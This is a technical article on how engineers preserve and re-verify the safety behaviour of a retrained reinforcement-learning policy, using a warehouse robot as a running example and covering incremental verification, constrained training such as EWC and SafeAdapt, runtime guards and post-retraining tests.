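Once the weights have left their intervals, the property needs a new proof, though the old one can reduce the work. Many verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They first calculate a cautious lower limit on the margin for the whole range of inputs. If that limit is too low to prove the property, they split the problem in two and calculate a limit for each part. The network's ReLU units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so a common way to split is by whether a unit's input is negative. Repeated splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the verifier has proved the property for every branch.

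*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that starts the new proof from the old tree. In a small worked example, a proof from scratch takes nine limit calculations. Starting from the five final branches of the old tree takes five, and leaving out splits that had helped little reduces this to three. On larger networks, the tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as a standard verifier when checking image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast when checking ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The tool calculates every limit with the new weights, so the new proof is as strong as one from scratch. The tool may also find a counterexample, an input for which the property no longer holds.

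The method requires both networks to have the same architecture, and works best when the weights have changed little. Ugare and colleagues prove that the two trees are identical when the change is small enough, and they found similar trees after practical updates such as quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. Thousands of reinforcement learning updates can move the weights much further, and a policy trained from a new random seed may have almost nothing in common with the old one. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same limitation for another type of verifier, which reuses old proofs branch by branch. After a large change, many old results no longer carry over, and the verifier may have to search even more.

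A new proof covers only the network's choice of action. To conclude that the robot stops in time, the engineer also needs a model of its brakes. On the old floor, the robot needed 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so braking at 3 metres left a gap of 1 metre. If the new floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from the same speed. Even if the proof shows that the retrained network chooses "brake" at every distance below 3 metres, a robot that starts braking at 3 metres will still hit the person.

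## Can training be constrained so that known behaviour stays the same?

Engineers can constrain retraining so that more of the earlier safety evidence still applies afterwards. Most constraints only make changed actions less likely. A few rule out certain changes altogether, but researchers have shown this only for small problems.

### Replay and imitation

Replay mixes stored steps from the old task into the new training data. If the owner retrains the warehouse robot on night-shift logs from empty aisles, the engineer can fill part of every batch with daytime steps with people present. Training then corrects scores that have drifted for those steps.

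Imitation uses the old policy's outputs as targets instead of stored rewards. The engineer keeps a copy of the old network and adds a term to the training loss that grows as the new network's outputs for stored states move away from the copy's. Operating logs can supply these states, even if they contain only sensor readings.

In the earlier coat example, one update raised the score for "go" in front of the person from 0.95 to 1.03, above the 1.00 for "brake". If the engineer now trains that score back towards 0.95 with the same step size of 0.2, each step removes a fifth of the remaining difference. The score falls to 1.014, 1.001 and then 0.991, so the robot brakes again after the third step. Because the two states share a weight, these steps also undo some of the learning at the coat, reducing the gain for "go" there from 0.10 to about 0.07.

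Neither method guarantees that any action will stay the same. The network's outputs may end up between the old and new targets, and nothing prevents the action from changing in a state unlike any of the stored ones.

Replay can also hinder new learning. Coursey and colleagues added it to PPO for their simulated running robot. PPO with replay forgot the least of the eight methods they compared, but its average reward was only 505, compared with 2,079 for ordinary PPO. It exceeded the speed limit less than ordinary PPO did, largely because it had not learned to run fast. On their other two benchmarks, which have larger state descriptions, the program ran out of memory. The soft actor-critic agents in the parking experiments did not have these problems, so the drawbacks of replay depend on the algorithm and the task.

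### Limits on how far the policy moves

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update, averaged over the visited states. A typical limit is 0.01.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 states, and an update leaves the policy unchanged in 999 of them. The divergence in the remaining state can then be as high as 10, and the update will still meet the limit. If the old policy was almost certain to brake in that state, the divergence is about −ln p, where p is the new probability of braking. A divergence of 10 gives p ≈ 0.00005, so the robot now almost never brakes there.

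A greedy robot changes its action as soon as the probability of braking falls below 50%. If the old policy was nearly certain to brake, this takes a divergence of about 0.69 (ln 2), so an average limit of 0.01 allows the change in up to 14 of every 1,000 states. If the old policy was close to undecided, the greedy action could change in all 1,000 states without exceeding the limit, because a fall from 55% to just under 50% produces a divergence of only 0.005.

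A limit on the largest divergence in any state would at least prevent an extreme change in a single state. The theoretical guarantees in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, depend on this maximum. The paper also points out that excluding tokens with extreme changes from the training calculation does not reduce the divergence between the two policies.

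TRPO also measures each update's divergence from the policy just before it, so small changes can add up. Suppose the robot draws its speed from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. A divergence limit of 0.01 lets the average speed change by 0.014 metres per second in one update. After 100 updates in the same direction, the robot could be 1.4 metres per second faster on average, even though every update stayed within the limit. An engineer who wants to preserve the released behaviour therefore has to measure divergence from the released policy, in states that matter for safety.

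PPO uses a simpler rule based on the ratio r = π′(a|s) / π(a|s), where a is the action the agent took. Its training objective is the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the estimated advantage, ε is usually 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes this as a one-sided limit. If the action was better than expected, raising its probability by more than 20% no longer improves the objective. If it was worse, lowering its probability by more than 20% doesn't either. This removes the incentive to go further, but the weights can still move further because of other states in the batch.

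Researchers disagree about how much clipping guarantees. *MAPO* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, derives a limit of order ε² on the KL divergence, which is about 0.02 at the usual setting. But the derivation assumes that every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, which clipping doesn't ensure. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the opposite view, that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a definite limit on divergence.

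The policy can change a lot even when the ratio stays inside the clipping range. If the probability of braking near a person falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio for "brake" is 0.81, so clipping has no effect, although "go" has become 20 times as likely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a structural flaw, because clipping reacts strongly to rare actions and can miss large shifts in common ones. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the ratio for a single sampled action as a noisy estimate of how far the whole policy has moved.

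Clipping also applies only to states in the current batch. The ratios from successive updates multiply, as Tang and Berseth show, so the ratio in a state can leave the permitted range after that state's batch has passed. For example, if one update takes the ratio in a state to 1.15, and a later update made for other states raises the same probability by another 10%, the ratio becomes 1.27, above the limit of 1.2.

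Anisimov and colleagues describe a method called SPoRt that does enforce a ratio limit at every step, by adjusting the action probabilities. If no action can become more than 1.01 times as likely as under the old policy, an unsafe episode of T steps can become at most 1.01ᵀ times as likely, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. If 1 in 10,000 episodes was unsafe under the old policy, the limit is about 2.7 in 10,000 for 100-step episodes. For 1,000-step episodes, the formula gives a probability above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

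### A penalty on churn

Tang and Berseth's own method, CHAIN, penalises changes outside the batch directly. At each update, the program draws a second batch of states from the agent's experience and adds the following penalty to the training loss:

λ × average of d(π_now(s̄), π_previous(s̄))

Here s̄ is a state in the second batch, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d measures the difference between the two policies' outputs. For policies that output probabilities, d is the KL divergence. The program compares the current network with the one from the update before. Comparing the policies before and after the coming update would be ideal, but the weights after that update don't exist yet. A similar penalty applies to the value network.

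Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with six algorithms on 20 tasks with live interaction and eight fixed datasets. It reduced churn and usually improved learning, even though churn can help agents explore. The policy penalty raised the average score on five of six maze datasets and lowered it on the other, from 30 to 27. The penalty helped most with larger networks, in which PPO showed more churn. With networks four times as wide, a simulated four-legged robot's average return was 3,014 without the penalty and 4,917 with it.

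These tests measured return, not whether the policy kept particular safe actions. CHAIN also compares each network with the one just before it, so small changes can add up, as they can under TRPO. An engineer could instead compare the new network with a fixed copy of the released policy, using logged states with people in them. The penalty would then be the same as the imitation term.

### Elastic weight consolidation

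Elastic weight consolidation protects weights instead of outputs. It needs old data only once, to estimate how important each weight is for the old behaviour. Retraining then minimises

loss on the new task + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its old value and Fᵢ is its importance. To calculate Fᵢ, the program takes recorded actions and works out how quickly the logarithm of each action's probability changes with the weight. It squares these rates and averages them. If the action probabilities depend strongly on a weight, moving it is expensive. With λ at 10, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the loss. The same move adds only 0.0005 for a weight of importance 0.01.

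For small movements, and ignoring interactions between weights, the penalty is approximately λ times the average KL divergence from the old policy in the recorded states. It therefore has the same weakness as any average. The approximation also fails when an almost certain action becomes much less likely. Suppose the old policy braked with a probability of 0.999 in one state, and training moves the scores until that probability is 0.5. The true divergence in that state is about 0.69, but the quadratic formula gives only 0.024, about a thirtieth of that.

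A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, as Anisimov and colleagues point out.

### Certifying a region of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The method looks for a region around the old weights in which every network provably meets a chosen requirement. If an update during retraining takes the weights outside this region, the method moves them back inside. The guarantee holds for any training data and any algorithm because it depends only on the final weights.

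They usually use a box, which gives every weight its own interval. In the earlier example, the state with the person has features (1, 0), so only the first weight of each action affects the scores, which are 1.00 for "brake" and 0.95 for "go". Suppose both weights may move by up to 0.02. "Brake" then scores between 0.98 and 1.02, and "go" between 0.93 and 0.97. The ranges don't overlap, so every network in the box brakes in this state. If the weights could move by 0.03, the ranges would overlap and the proof would fail.

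Without clipping, the update at the coat would raise the two weights for "go" by 0.08 and 0.06. Clipping reduces the first increase to 0.02. The second weight's input is zero in front of the person, so its interval can be wide enough to allow the full increase of 0.06. "Go" then scores 0.97 in front of the person, and the robot still brakes. At the coat, the score for "go" rises by 0.052 instead of 0.10, but further updates can bring the rise to 0.10 by increasing the second weight by 0.14 in total.

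A state that the requirement leaves out has no such protection. If someone stands at an angle that gives the features (0.9, 0.4), the same weights raise "go" by 0.074, which could be enough to change the action.

In a network with several layers, the program calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can reach for any weights in the box, and passes these ranges to the next layer. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. As in the earlier interval proofs, the ranges can be too wide, and the excess grows with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network the weights in the early layers may get such narrow intervals that they are effectively frozen.

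The program finds a large box by widening the intervals as long as the calculated worst case still meets the requirement. The largest box isn't always the most useful, because much of its size can come from weights that hardly affect the output. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers used a small sample of the next task's data to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. Accuracy on that task was 0.73, compared with 0.20 for a box chosen without the sample.

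The paper's experiments used classifiers and set a requirement for average accuracy on old tasks. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence from 1,000 independent test examples, the paper's formula adds 3.9 percentage points for sampling error, so the classifier must score 93.9% on the sample. Because the requirement covers only the average, a robot could meet it and still fail in the few states where a person steps out in front of it.

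### How SafeAdapt applies this to policies

Anisimov and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning, and their version, SafeAdapt, requires a safe action in every safety-critical state. The engineer writes a rule that labels unsafe actions, such as moving towards a hole from the square next to it. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the safety-critical ones and the safe actions in each. A box exists only if the old policy is already safe in all the listed states. In the experiments, the researchers gave the old policy extra training on these states before they looked for a box.

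The program then searches for the largest box in which the safe actions together always have a high enough probability. If a state has n safe actions, a total above n/(n + 1) guarantees that the most probable action is safe:

1. Let S be the total probability of the safe actions, with S > n/(n + 1).
2. The average probability of a safe action is S/n, which is greater than 1/(n + 1). The most probable safe action is at least as likely as this average.
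3. The unsafe actions share the remaining 1 − S, which is less than 1/(n + 1). No single unsafe action can exceed this.
4. The most probable safe action is therefore more likely than any unsafe one, and a greedy agent takes it.

With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. A total just below the threshold does not guarantee that the agent acts safely, and raising the total can even make it switch from a safe action to an unsafe one. In one of the paper's examples, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, so the agent acts safely. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the most probable action is now unsafe. A training bonus for the total probability of safe actions would therefore not guarantee safety by itself.

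SafeAdapt uses the threshold for the state with the most safe actions throughout, since a total above it is sufficient in the other states too. The agent then trains on the new task with PPO. After each update, the program sets any weight outside its interval to the nearest end:

θ ← clip(θ, θ_old − α, θ_old + α)

where α is the permitted movement for each weight. Every version of the policy during retraining is therefore inside the box, as well as the final one.

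### What SafeAdapt preserved

The table compares SafeAdapt with elastic weight consolidation in Frozen Lake, after retraining on a new layout with ten random seeds.

| Result after retraining | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical states with a safe action, original layout | 94% | 100% |
| Safe episodes, original layout | 60% | 100% |
| Average reward, original layout | 0.30 | 0.90 |
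| Average reward, new layout | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The spread between seeds suggests that elastic weight consolidation produced six safe policies out of ten, and that at most three of those still reached the original goal. SafeAdapt kept all ten safe, though one apparently no longer reached the goal. The certificate covers only safety, so a robot that permanently stopped moving could satisfy it.

In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt was also safe in every critical state and earned as much reward on the new task as unconstrained training. On the largest Frozen Lake map (8 by 8 squares), its average reward on the new layout was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the other two methods. The researchers used the same network for all map sizes, and a larger network might have done better.

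The guarantee requires a finite list of states, which a warehouse robot with a laser scanner doesn't have. An engineer could divide the readings into ranges and calculate score limits for each whole range, but those limits would be even wider, so the weights could change less. The labels must also be complete, because the guarantee doesn't cover a danger the engineer forgets to label, such as reversing.

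The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. With three safe actions, the threshold is 3/4, so an agent that instead samples from its action probabilities could still take an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time. The box also may not contain a policy that does the new task well, or even one that still does the old task well.

### Runtime guards and falling back to the old policy

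A runtime guard restricts the robot's actions without restricting training. The braking guard from the earlier example blocks an unsafe "go" whatever the new weights are, but retraining can still change the robot's action in any state where the guard permits more than one.

The guard needs working sensors and a model of the brakes. SafeAdapt needs only the labels, although an engineer may need a similar model to write them. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that guards can mask forgetting. Suppose the old policy braked for people by itself, but the retrained one drives at them until the guard intervenes. Both robots may avoid collisions, but the second depends entirely on the guard to do so. If a sensor fault disables the guard, only the first will still brake. An engineer can detect this change by recording every intervention.

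Falling back to the old policy protects individual actions most firmly. The robot keeps both networks and uses a switch to select the old one under the old conditions and the new one elsewhere. As long as the switch selects the old network, the robot's response to a given input cannot change, because that network's weights never changed. In Frozen Lake, the input identifies the layout, so such a switch would preserve the original policy completely, without any certificate.

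In a warehouse, the switch can fail. Coursey and colleagues assume that the agent is notified when conditions change, and note that subtler changes would be harder to detect. Conditions can also change during an episode. If the new policy is driving at 2 metres per second when the switch hands control to the old policy 2 metres from a person, the old policy starts in a state it never reached through its own careful driving. It may correctly choose "brake" and still hit the person. The switch therefore has to hand over early enough, and the engineer needs evidence that the old policy can recover from the states in which it takes over.

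### When old behaviour should not be preserved

Preserving old behaviour also preserves old mistakes. If the old policy stopped the robot for every coat on a hook, a new policy trained to imitate it will learn to do the same. Coursey and colleagues found that, with elastic weight consolidation, a running robot trained without a safety penalty kept exceeding its speed limit almost as much as before. Its average safety cost was 6,423, compared with 7,368 for ordinary PPO.

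They also tried giving less importance to weights that mattered for costly actions, so that training could change them more freely. The safety cost fell only to 6,294, because this let the robot forget unsafe behaviour but didn't reward it for learning safe behaviour. When they instead subtracted the safety cost from the reward and kept the original importance formula, the cost fell to 393 and the average reward fell from 2,037 to 1,631.

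An engineer can avoid some inherited mistakes by choosing what to protect. With imitation, the engineer can leave the coat states out of the stored set or correct their actions first. SafeAdapt goes further by preserving a set of safe actions in each state, rather than the old policy's single choice of action.

Constraints may also block learning that the robot needs, but the evidence for this is mixed. On Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, PPO with elastic weight consolidation succeeded in 88% of attempts, almost the same as the 89% for ordinary PPO. The method that combined elastic weight consolidation with the safety penalty succeeded in only 14%, compared with 85% for CPO, an algorithm with a built-in safety limit. The safety penalty therefore caused most of the drop in success. However, elastic weight consolidation also did little to preserve earlier learning, reducing the measure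 of forgetting only from 0.44 to 0.37.

Hard limits can block learning more completely, especially after several rounds of retraining. To protect several tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep the weights within the regions for all of those tasks at once, and this shared region can only shrink as tasks are added. If a new task requires "go" in a state where the certificate permits only "brake", training within the shared region cannot produce that action.

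That may be the right outcome if a person is standing there. But if the old label was wrong, or the warehouse has since put a barrier between the robot and the person, the engineer has to correct the label and calculate a new box. If the old policy is unsafe under the corrected labels, as could happen with a smoother floor, it needs repair before any box can be calculated.

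## Which tests should be run after retraining?

Training constraints, runtime guards and a switch back to the old policy all leave the robot free to change some of its actions. It therefore still needs tests before it drives among people again. The following order combines methods that researchers have mostly studied separately:

1. Freeze both sets of weights, the preprocessing and the environment version.
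2. Run both policies on stored states and rank the states where they disagree.
3. Judge each changed action with a test oracle.
4. Resume episodes from the disagreement states, then run complete episodes from ordinary starts.
5. Search for failures that the stored states cannot contain.
6. Add every confirmed failure to a permanent test set, and keep a hidden set that training never uses.

### Freezing both versions

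If the robot's laser scanner gets a new filter in the same week as the robot gets new weights, either could cause a changed action. The engineer therefore saves the old and new weights, the filter, the simulator version and the number format of the robot's computer, and changes none of them during the tests.

People in the simulator also move at random. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random event in the simulator. A policy that always takes its most likely action then produces the same episode each time it runs a given test case. The engineer can check the set-up by running the old policy twice on the same test cases. If the two runs differ, the fault is in the set-up, and any comparison with the retrained policy would be meaningless.

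If the warehouse also has a new floor, the engineer should test both policies in two versions of the simulator, one for each floor. Suppose the old policy has no collisions on the old floor and three on the new one, while the retrained policy has five on the old floor and none on the new one. Retraining eliminated the collisions on the new floor, as the owner wanted, but the robot is no longer safe in the part of the building that still has the old floor.

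Freezing the simulator makes the tests repeatable, but it doesn't make them realistic. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, both policies will look safer than they are.

### Ranking the disagreements

The engineer feeds every stored reading to both networks, along with its history if the policy has a memory. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the two policies agree throughout 2,940 of 3,000 logged episodes. The table groups the other 60 by the situation in which the policies first disagree. The harm score, from 0 to 100, is the engineer's estimate of how bad the new action could be, and the last column gives the retrained policy's action gap.

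| Situation | Old and new action | Episodes | Harm score | Episodes × harm | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind corner | brake, go | 8 | 60 | 480 | 0.30 |
| Person 2 to 3 m ahead | brake, go | 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.02 |
| Coat on a hook | brake, go | 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Reversing forklift | brake, go | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Empty aisle | go, brake | 17 | 1 | 17 | 0.01 |

Ranking disagreements by frequency times harm puts the coats above the forklift, although the forklift could kill someone. The engineer should therefore judge every disagreement in a safety-critical state and use the ranking only to decide which of the others to look at first. The frequencies also come from the old policy, and the retrained robot may meet forklifts more often.

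The action gap helps the engineer decide how many nearby readings to test. With a gap of 0.02, a slightly different distance may turn "go" back into "brake", so the action at the stored reading is a poor guide to the actions at nearby readings. A small gap doesn't justify giving a test lower priority, because the scores used to calculate the gap may not reflect rare harm.

Some states belong in the test even if the old and retrained policies choose the same action in them. These include states at the sites of past accidents and near misses, and safety-critical states in which the retrained policy still chooses to brake, but only by a narrow margin.

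The old policy's logs may contain few dangerous situations, but a search can find more. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, start with a program that looks for any sequence of actions that completes the task, such as reaching the end of a Super Mario level. Whenever the program runs into danger, it goes back and tries another action. The tests start the agent near the states where the program had to turn back, because one action there leads to harm and another does not. The search doesn't use the agent's policy, so the same tests suit both the old and the retrained version. The tests only cover states near the route that the program found.

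### Choosing a test oracle

A test oracle is a rule for judging an action or outcome. The simplest is "same as before", which would reject all 60 changed episodes, including the 30 in which the robot correctly no longer brakes for coats. It would also accept every old mistake that the retrained policy repeats, such as reversing without checking behind the robot.

Amazon requires a retrained policy to keep an earlier action only where somebody has already checked that decision. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes tests for the policy that decides which Alexa app should handle a spoken request. When users report a fault, the team stores a few requests that went wrong and a few similar ones that show the desired behaviour, then replays them all on each new policy before release. On a request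 that shows the desired behaviour, the new policy passes only if its most likely action is the logged one. On a request that went wrong, any action except the logged mistake passes.

Under the second rule, a robot can pass even if it makes a different mistake. One that once hit a shelf by turning left would pass if it now drove straight ahead into a person. Also, an Alexa request needs only one decision, whereas a robot's action may not cause harm until several steps later.

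For robots, an engineer can check the retrained policy's actions against a forbidden-action rule. The braking guard described earlier allows "go" at distance d and speed v only if d − 0.5v − v²/2 is at least 1. With a person 3 metres away, the result is 2 at a speed of 1 metre per second and 0 at 2 metres per second. A switch from "brake" to "go" is therefore acceptable at the lower speed but forbidden at the higher one. A rule like this takes almost no computation, so the engineer can apply it to every stored state.

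However, this rule assumes that the person stands still. Suppose they walk towards the robot at 1 metre per second. Even at the lower speed, the robot keeps moving for half a second before it brakes and takes another second to stop. It travels 1 metre in that time and the person walks 1.5 metres, which leaves them half a metre apart. That is too close. A simulation that includes the walking person would show this, so the engineer needs to check the outcome as well as the action.

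The return is a poor substitute for either check, because a policy can earn a high return and still cause harm. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little reward.

Sometimes nobody can say exactly what the robot should do, but an engineer can still say how its behaviour should change with the situation. Checking for that change is called metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool that sets the starting conditions for a policy, runs the tests and records them, supports this method among others. The engineer might require that if the robot brakes for a person at 3 metres, it also brakes when the same person is at 2.5 metres and nothing else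 has changed. A robot that brakes at 3 metres but not at 2.5 has a fault. Passing the test doesn't show that the robot is safe, though, because a robot that never brakes would also pass.

An expert needs to judge the remaining cases, such as whether a robot may pass a person who has waved it on. The expert should see the situation and the two actions without knowing which policy chose which action. Otherwise, loyalty to the old behaviour or hopes for the new one may influence the verdict. Experts are slow, and they can miss consequences that develop over many steps.

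### Running whole episodes

After judging single actions, the engineer starts the simulator from each state where the old and retrained policies disagree, and lets the retrained policy drive to the end of the episode. These runs also help make the old logs usable as evidence for the new weights.

One run from each state is rarely enough, because people may react differently each time. If a new action leads to a collision in one of ten continuations, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. With 29 runs, each with a different random key, that chance falls to about 5%. Testing all 60 states this way takes 1,740 runs.

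The engineer should also run the old policy from the same states with the same random keys, to tell whether a collision is a regression or was already unavoidable from the starting state. The two runs soon stop being directly comparable, because once the robots are in different places, the same random number may move a simulated worker towards one robot and away from the other. The engineer should therefore compare collision rates over many keys instead of pairs of single runs.

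Each run should continue to the end of the episode. Betten and colleagues counted a failure only if the episode ended within ten steps. That limit suits small video games, but for a robot that decides twice a second, ten steps last only five seconds. A robot that stops across an aisle might cause an accident a minute later, when someone walks around it into the path of a forklift.

Resumed runs start from states that the old policy reached, so the engineer also needs complete runs from the loading bay, in which the retrained policy makes every decision. In the earlier braking example, the robot would reach the dangerous state missing from the old log, 3 metres from a person at full speed, during such a run.

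Most of these complete runs pass through quiet aisles, so they rarely expose the failures of a good policy. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) used four agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The agent with 56 failures would have a 57% chance of completing 1,000 such tests without a failure.

### Does guided search beat random testing?

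Testers can search for failures more actively than they would with ordinary runs. In fuzz testing, a program repeatedly changes the starting conditions, such as a person's position, the weight of the load or the robot's initial speed, then runs the policy and checks the result. Guided fuzzers and other search-based methods use earlier results to choose what to try next. They might further vary a start that nearly led to a crash, whereas random testing picks each new start without regard to earlier ones.

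Two comparisons from July 2026 differ on whether guidance helps. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran random testing and five guided methods for 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated this five times. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer that favours starting states where a small change has a large effect on the reward. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot on rough ground, and CARLA is a driving simulator.

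| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Other four guided methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 5,731 | 5,861 | 1,045 to 5,455 |
| BipedalWalker | 8,026 | 11,945 | 97 to 7,330 |
| CARLA | 157 | 291 | 77 to 195 |

On the two simpler tasks, random testing came second because it spent no time calculating where to look next. In CARLA, each test takes so long that random testing completed only about 2,400 in 12 hours, compared with more than 600,000 in MountainCar. Choosing each test carefully is then more worthwhile, and three guided methods found more crashes than random testing. But the CARLA results varied a lot between repetitions, with MDPFuzz's standard deviation at 55% of its average.

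Lin and colleagues asked how many tests each method needs to find the first failure, and used agents that fail much less often. They also tried their own method, which spreads tests evenly over the possible starting states but first runs those that people would expect to be hardest.

| Task | Random testing | Four guided methods | Hardest starts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 658 to 2,341 | 63 |
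| Lunar Lander | 533 | 567 to 836 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 to more than 96,000 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,117 to 4,008 | 525 |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, random testing found the first failure sooner than all four guided methods. Most of those methods rely on the reward, but every successful run in Cart Pole earns the same 500 points, so the reward doesn't indicate where a failure might be. In Mountain Car, the starting states around the failures had low rewards, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful runs it used as preparation.

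The warehouse robot is more like Lin and colleagues' agents, because it rarely fails and most of its runs earn similar returns. The engineer could begin with random tests and the hardest starting conditions, such as a full load, a blind corner and a person walking towards the robot. A guided search would probably work better if it used the robot's smallest distance to a person in each run instead of the return, because this distance shrinks before a collision.

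Testing from hard starting states relies on a guess about where the policy will fail. In Mountain Car, the guess was slightly wrong, which made the method less efficient. Lin and colleagues also found isolated failures far from where they expected them, and they cite earlier work in which an agent succeeded at a difficult task but failed at an easier one. Some tests should therefore begin from easy starting states too.

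Many crashes can also come from the same fault. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. A method based on a generative model found 188 crashes in about ten groups. The starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so Kang and colleagues suggest combining several methods.

A failure counts as a fault in the robot's policy only if a better policy could have avoided it. If the simulator places a person 10 centimetres in front of a robot moving at full speed, no policy could prevent the crash. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained policy completed the task from the same starting state. This check can discard real faults because the second policy can also fail. The one they used in CARLA failed in 2.5% of random tests.

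### Tests that fit the old policy too closely

Many search methods are fitted to one policy. Zolfagharian and colleagues' method groups states by the agent's action scores and trains a program to predict which episodes will fail. Retraining changes those scores, so a predictor built before retraining may no longer identify the episodes likely to fail. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, train a predictor on the agent's failures during training. On three simulated tasks, it found 50% more failures than an earlier method that picks the most promising of many random starts. After retraining on night-shift data from empty aisles, however, the latest training failures would involve no people, so a predictor trained on them would have no data on failures that do.

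A collection of the old policy's failures can also miss the new policy's failures. Betten and colleagues measured how often policies share failures in four small versions of Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies per game and tested 20 strong ones on failures they had found by searching with one other policy. About 88% of the 20 policies failed these tests in Space Invaders, but only about 25% did in Breakout. An engineer who reran only the old robot's failures might therefore see the retrained robot pass most of them and miss the situations in which it does fail.

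One method chooses tests by running every policy in a selection group on each candidate test. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, so if 12 of 15 fail, the difficulty is 0.8. If all 15 fail, the score is set to zero because the task may be impossible. The method also sorts the tests by how confident the policies are at the start and by how much their paths differ, then keeps only the hardest test in each category so that the collection doesn't fill up with copies of one hard situation.

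The candidate tests were failures that MDPFuzz had found with one policy. Tests chosen using 15 policies gave the 20 evaluation policies a higher average failure rate than tests chosen using a single policy, by about 17 percentage points in Breakout and 5 to 10 points in the other three games. Each extra policy used for selection improved the tests less than the one before, while the computation needed rose in proportion to the number of policies.

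The warehouse team could build such a group from earlier releases and from policies trained with other random seeds. Policies trained from the same weights may share weaknesses, so the group needs some with a different origin. The team should also review tests that every policy fails. If all 15 robots hit the same person and a careful human driver would have stopped, that test is the most important in the collection, even though removing it makes sense when measuring a policy's skill.

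### Searching for differences between two policies

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and examines where their results differ. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find situations in which an agent could have done better. The method first runs ordinary safety tests and saves everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records alone. Finally, a fuzzer varies the starting state, runs both agents from it, and reports a fault whenever the challenger earns a higher total reward. Over five simulated control tasks, the method reported an average of 2,518 faults per task.

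This count includes every difference in reward, however small, so it doesn't show how many dangers were found. A challenger could win by driving faster past people. He and colleagues point out that a team can add other concerns to the reward, but the result then depends on how heavily the reward weights them. They also take a challenger's failure to win as a sign that the tested agent is close to the best possible, but the challenger learned only from that agent's records and may share its blind spots.

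The method was designed to find room for improvement in one agent, not to compare successive versions. An engineer could adapt it by using the old policy as the challenger and replacing the reward with a safety check. The fuzzer would then look for starting states from which the robot keeps a safe distance under the old policy but not under the retrained one. Each result would be a regression, and the team would not have to train a second agent. The adapted search would still miss any fault the two versions share, and He and colleagues' approach assumes that the policy and the environment contain no randomness.

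Searches of this kind try one starting state at a time and cannot cover them all. Lin and colleagues' humanoid has 47 adjustable starting values. Testing every combination of just two settings per value would take 2⁴⁷ runs, or about 140 trillion.

A formal comparison covers every input in a chosen region, such as all readings with a person between 1 and 3 metres away and a speed of up to 2 metres per second. The verifier proves that the two networks choose the same action everywhere in the region, finds an input where they differ, or runs out of time.

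A verifier can set much tighter limits on how far the two networks' outputs differ by tracking the difference directly than by calculating each network's output range separately. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2.00 in the old network and by 2.02 in the retrained one, and the input lies between 0 and 10. The outputs then range from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 20.2. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −20 to 20.2. Tracked directly, the difference is 0.02 times the input, which is at most 0.2. The verifier carries such limits through both networks layer by layer, and splits the region into smaller parts where the limits are too wide. If the rival action's output never rises by more than the action gap relative to the old choice's output, the robot's action stays the same.

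Requiring identical actions is often too strict, because it would also rule out improvements. A better requirement is that the retrained policy brakes wherever the old policy brakes in this region. This allows the retrained robot to brake earlier, but not later.

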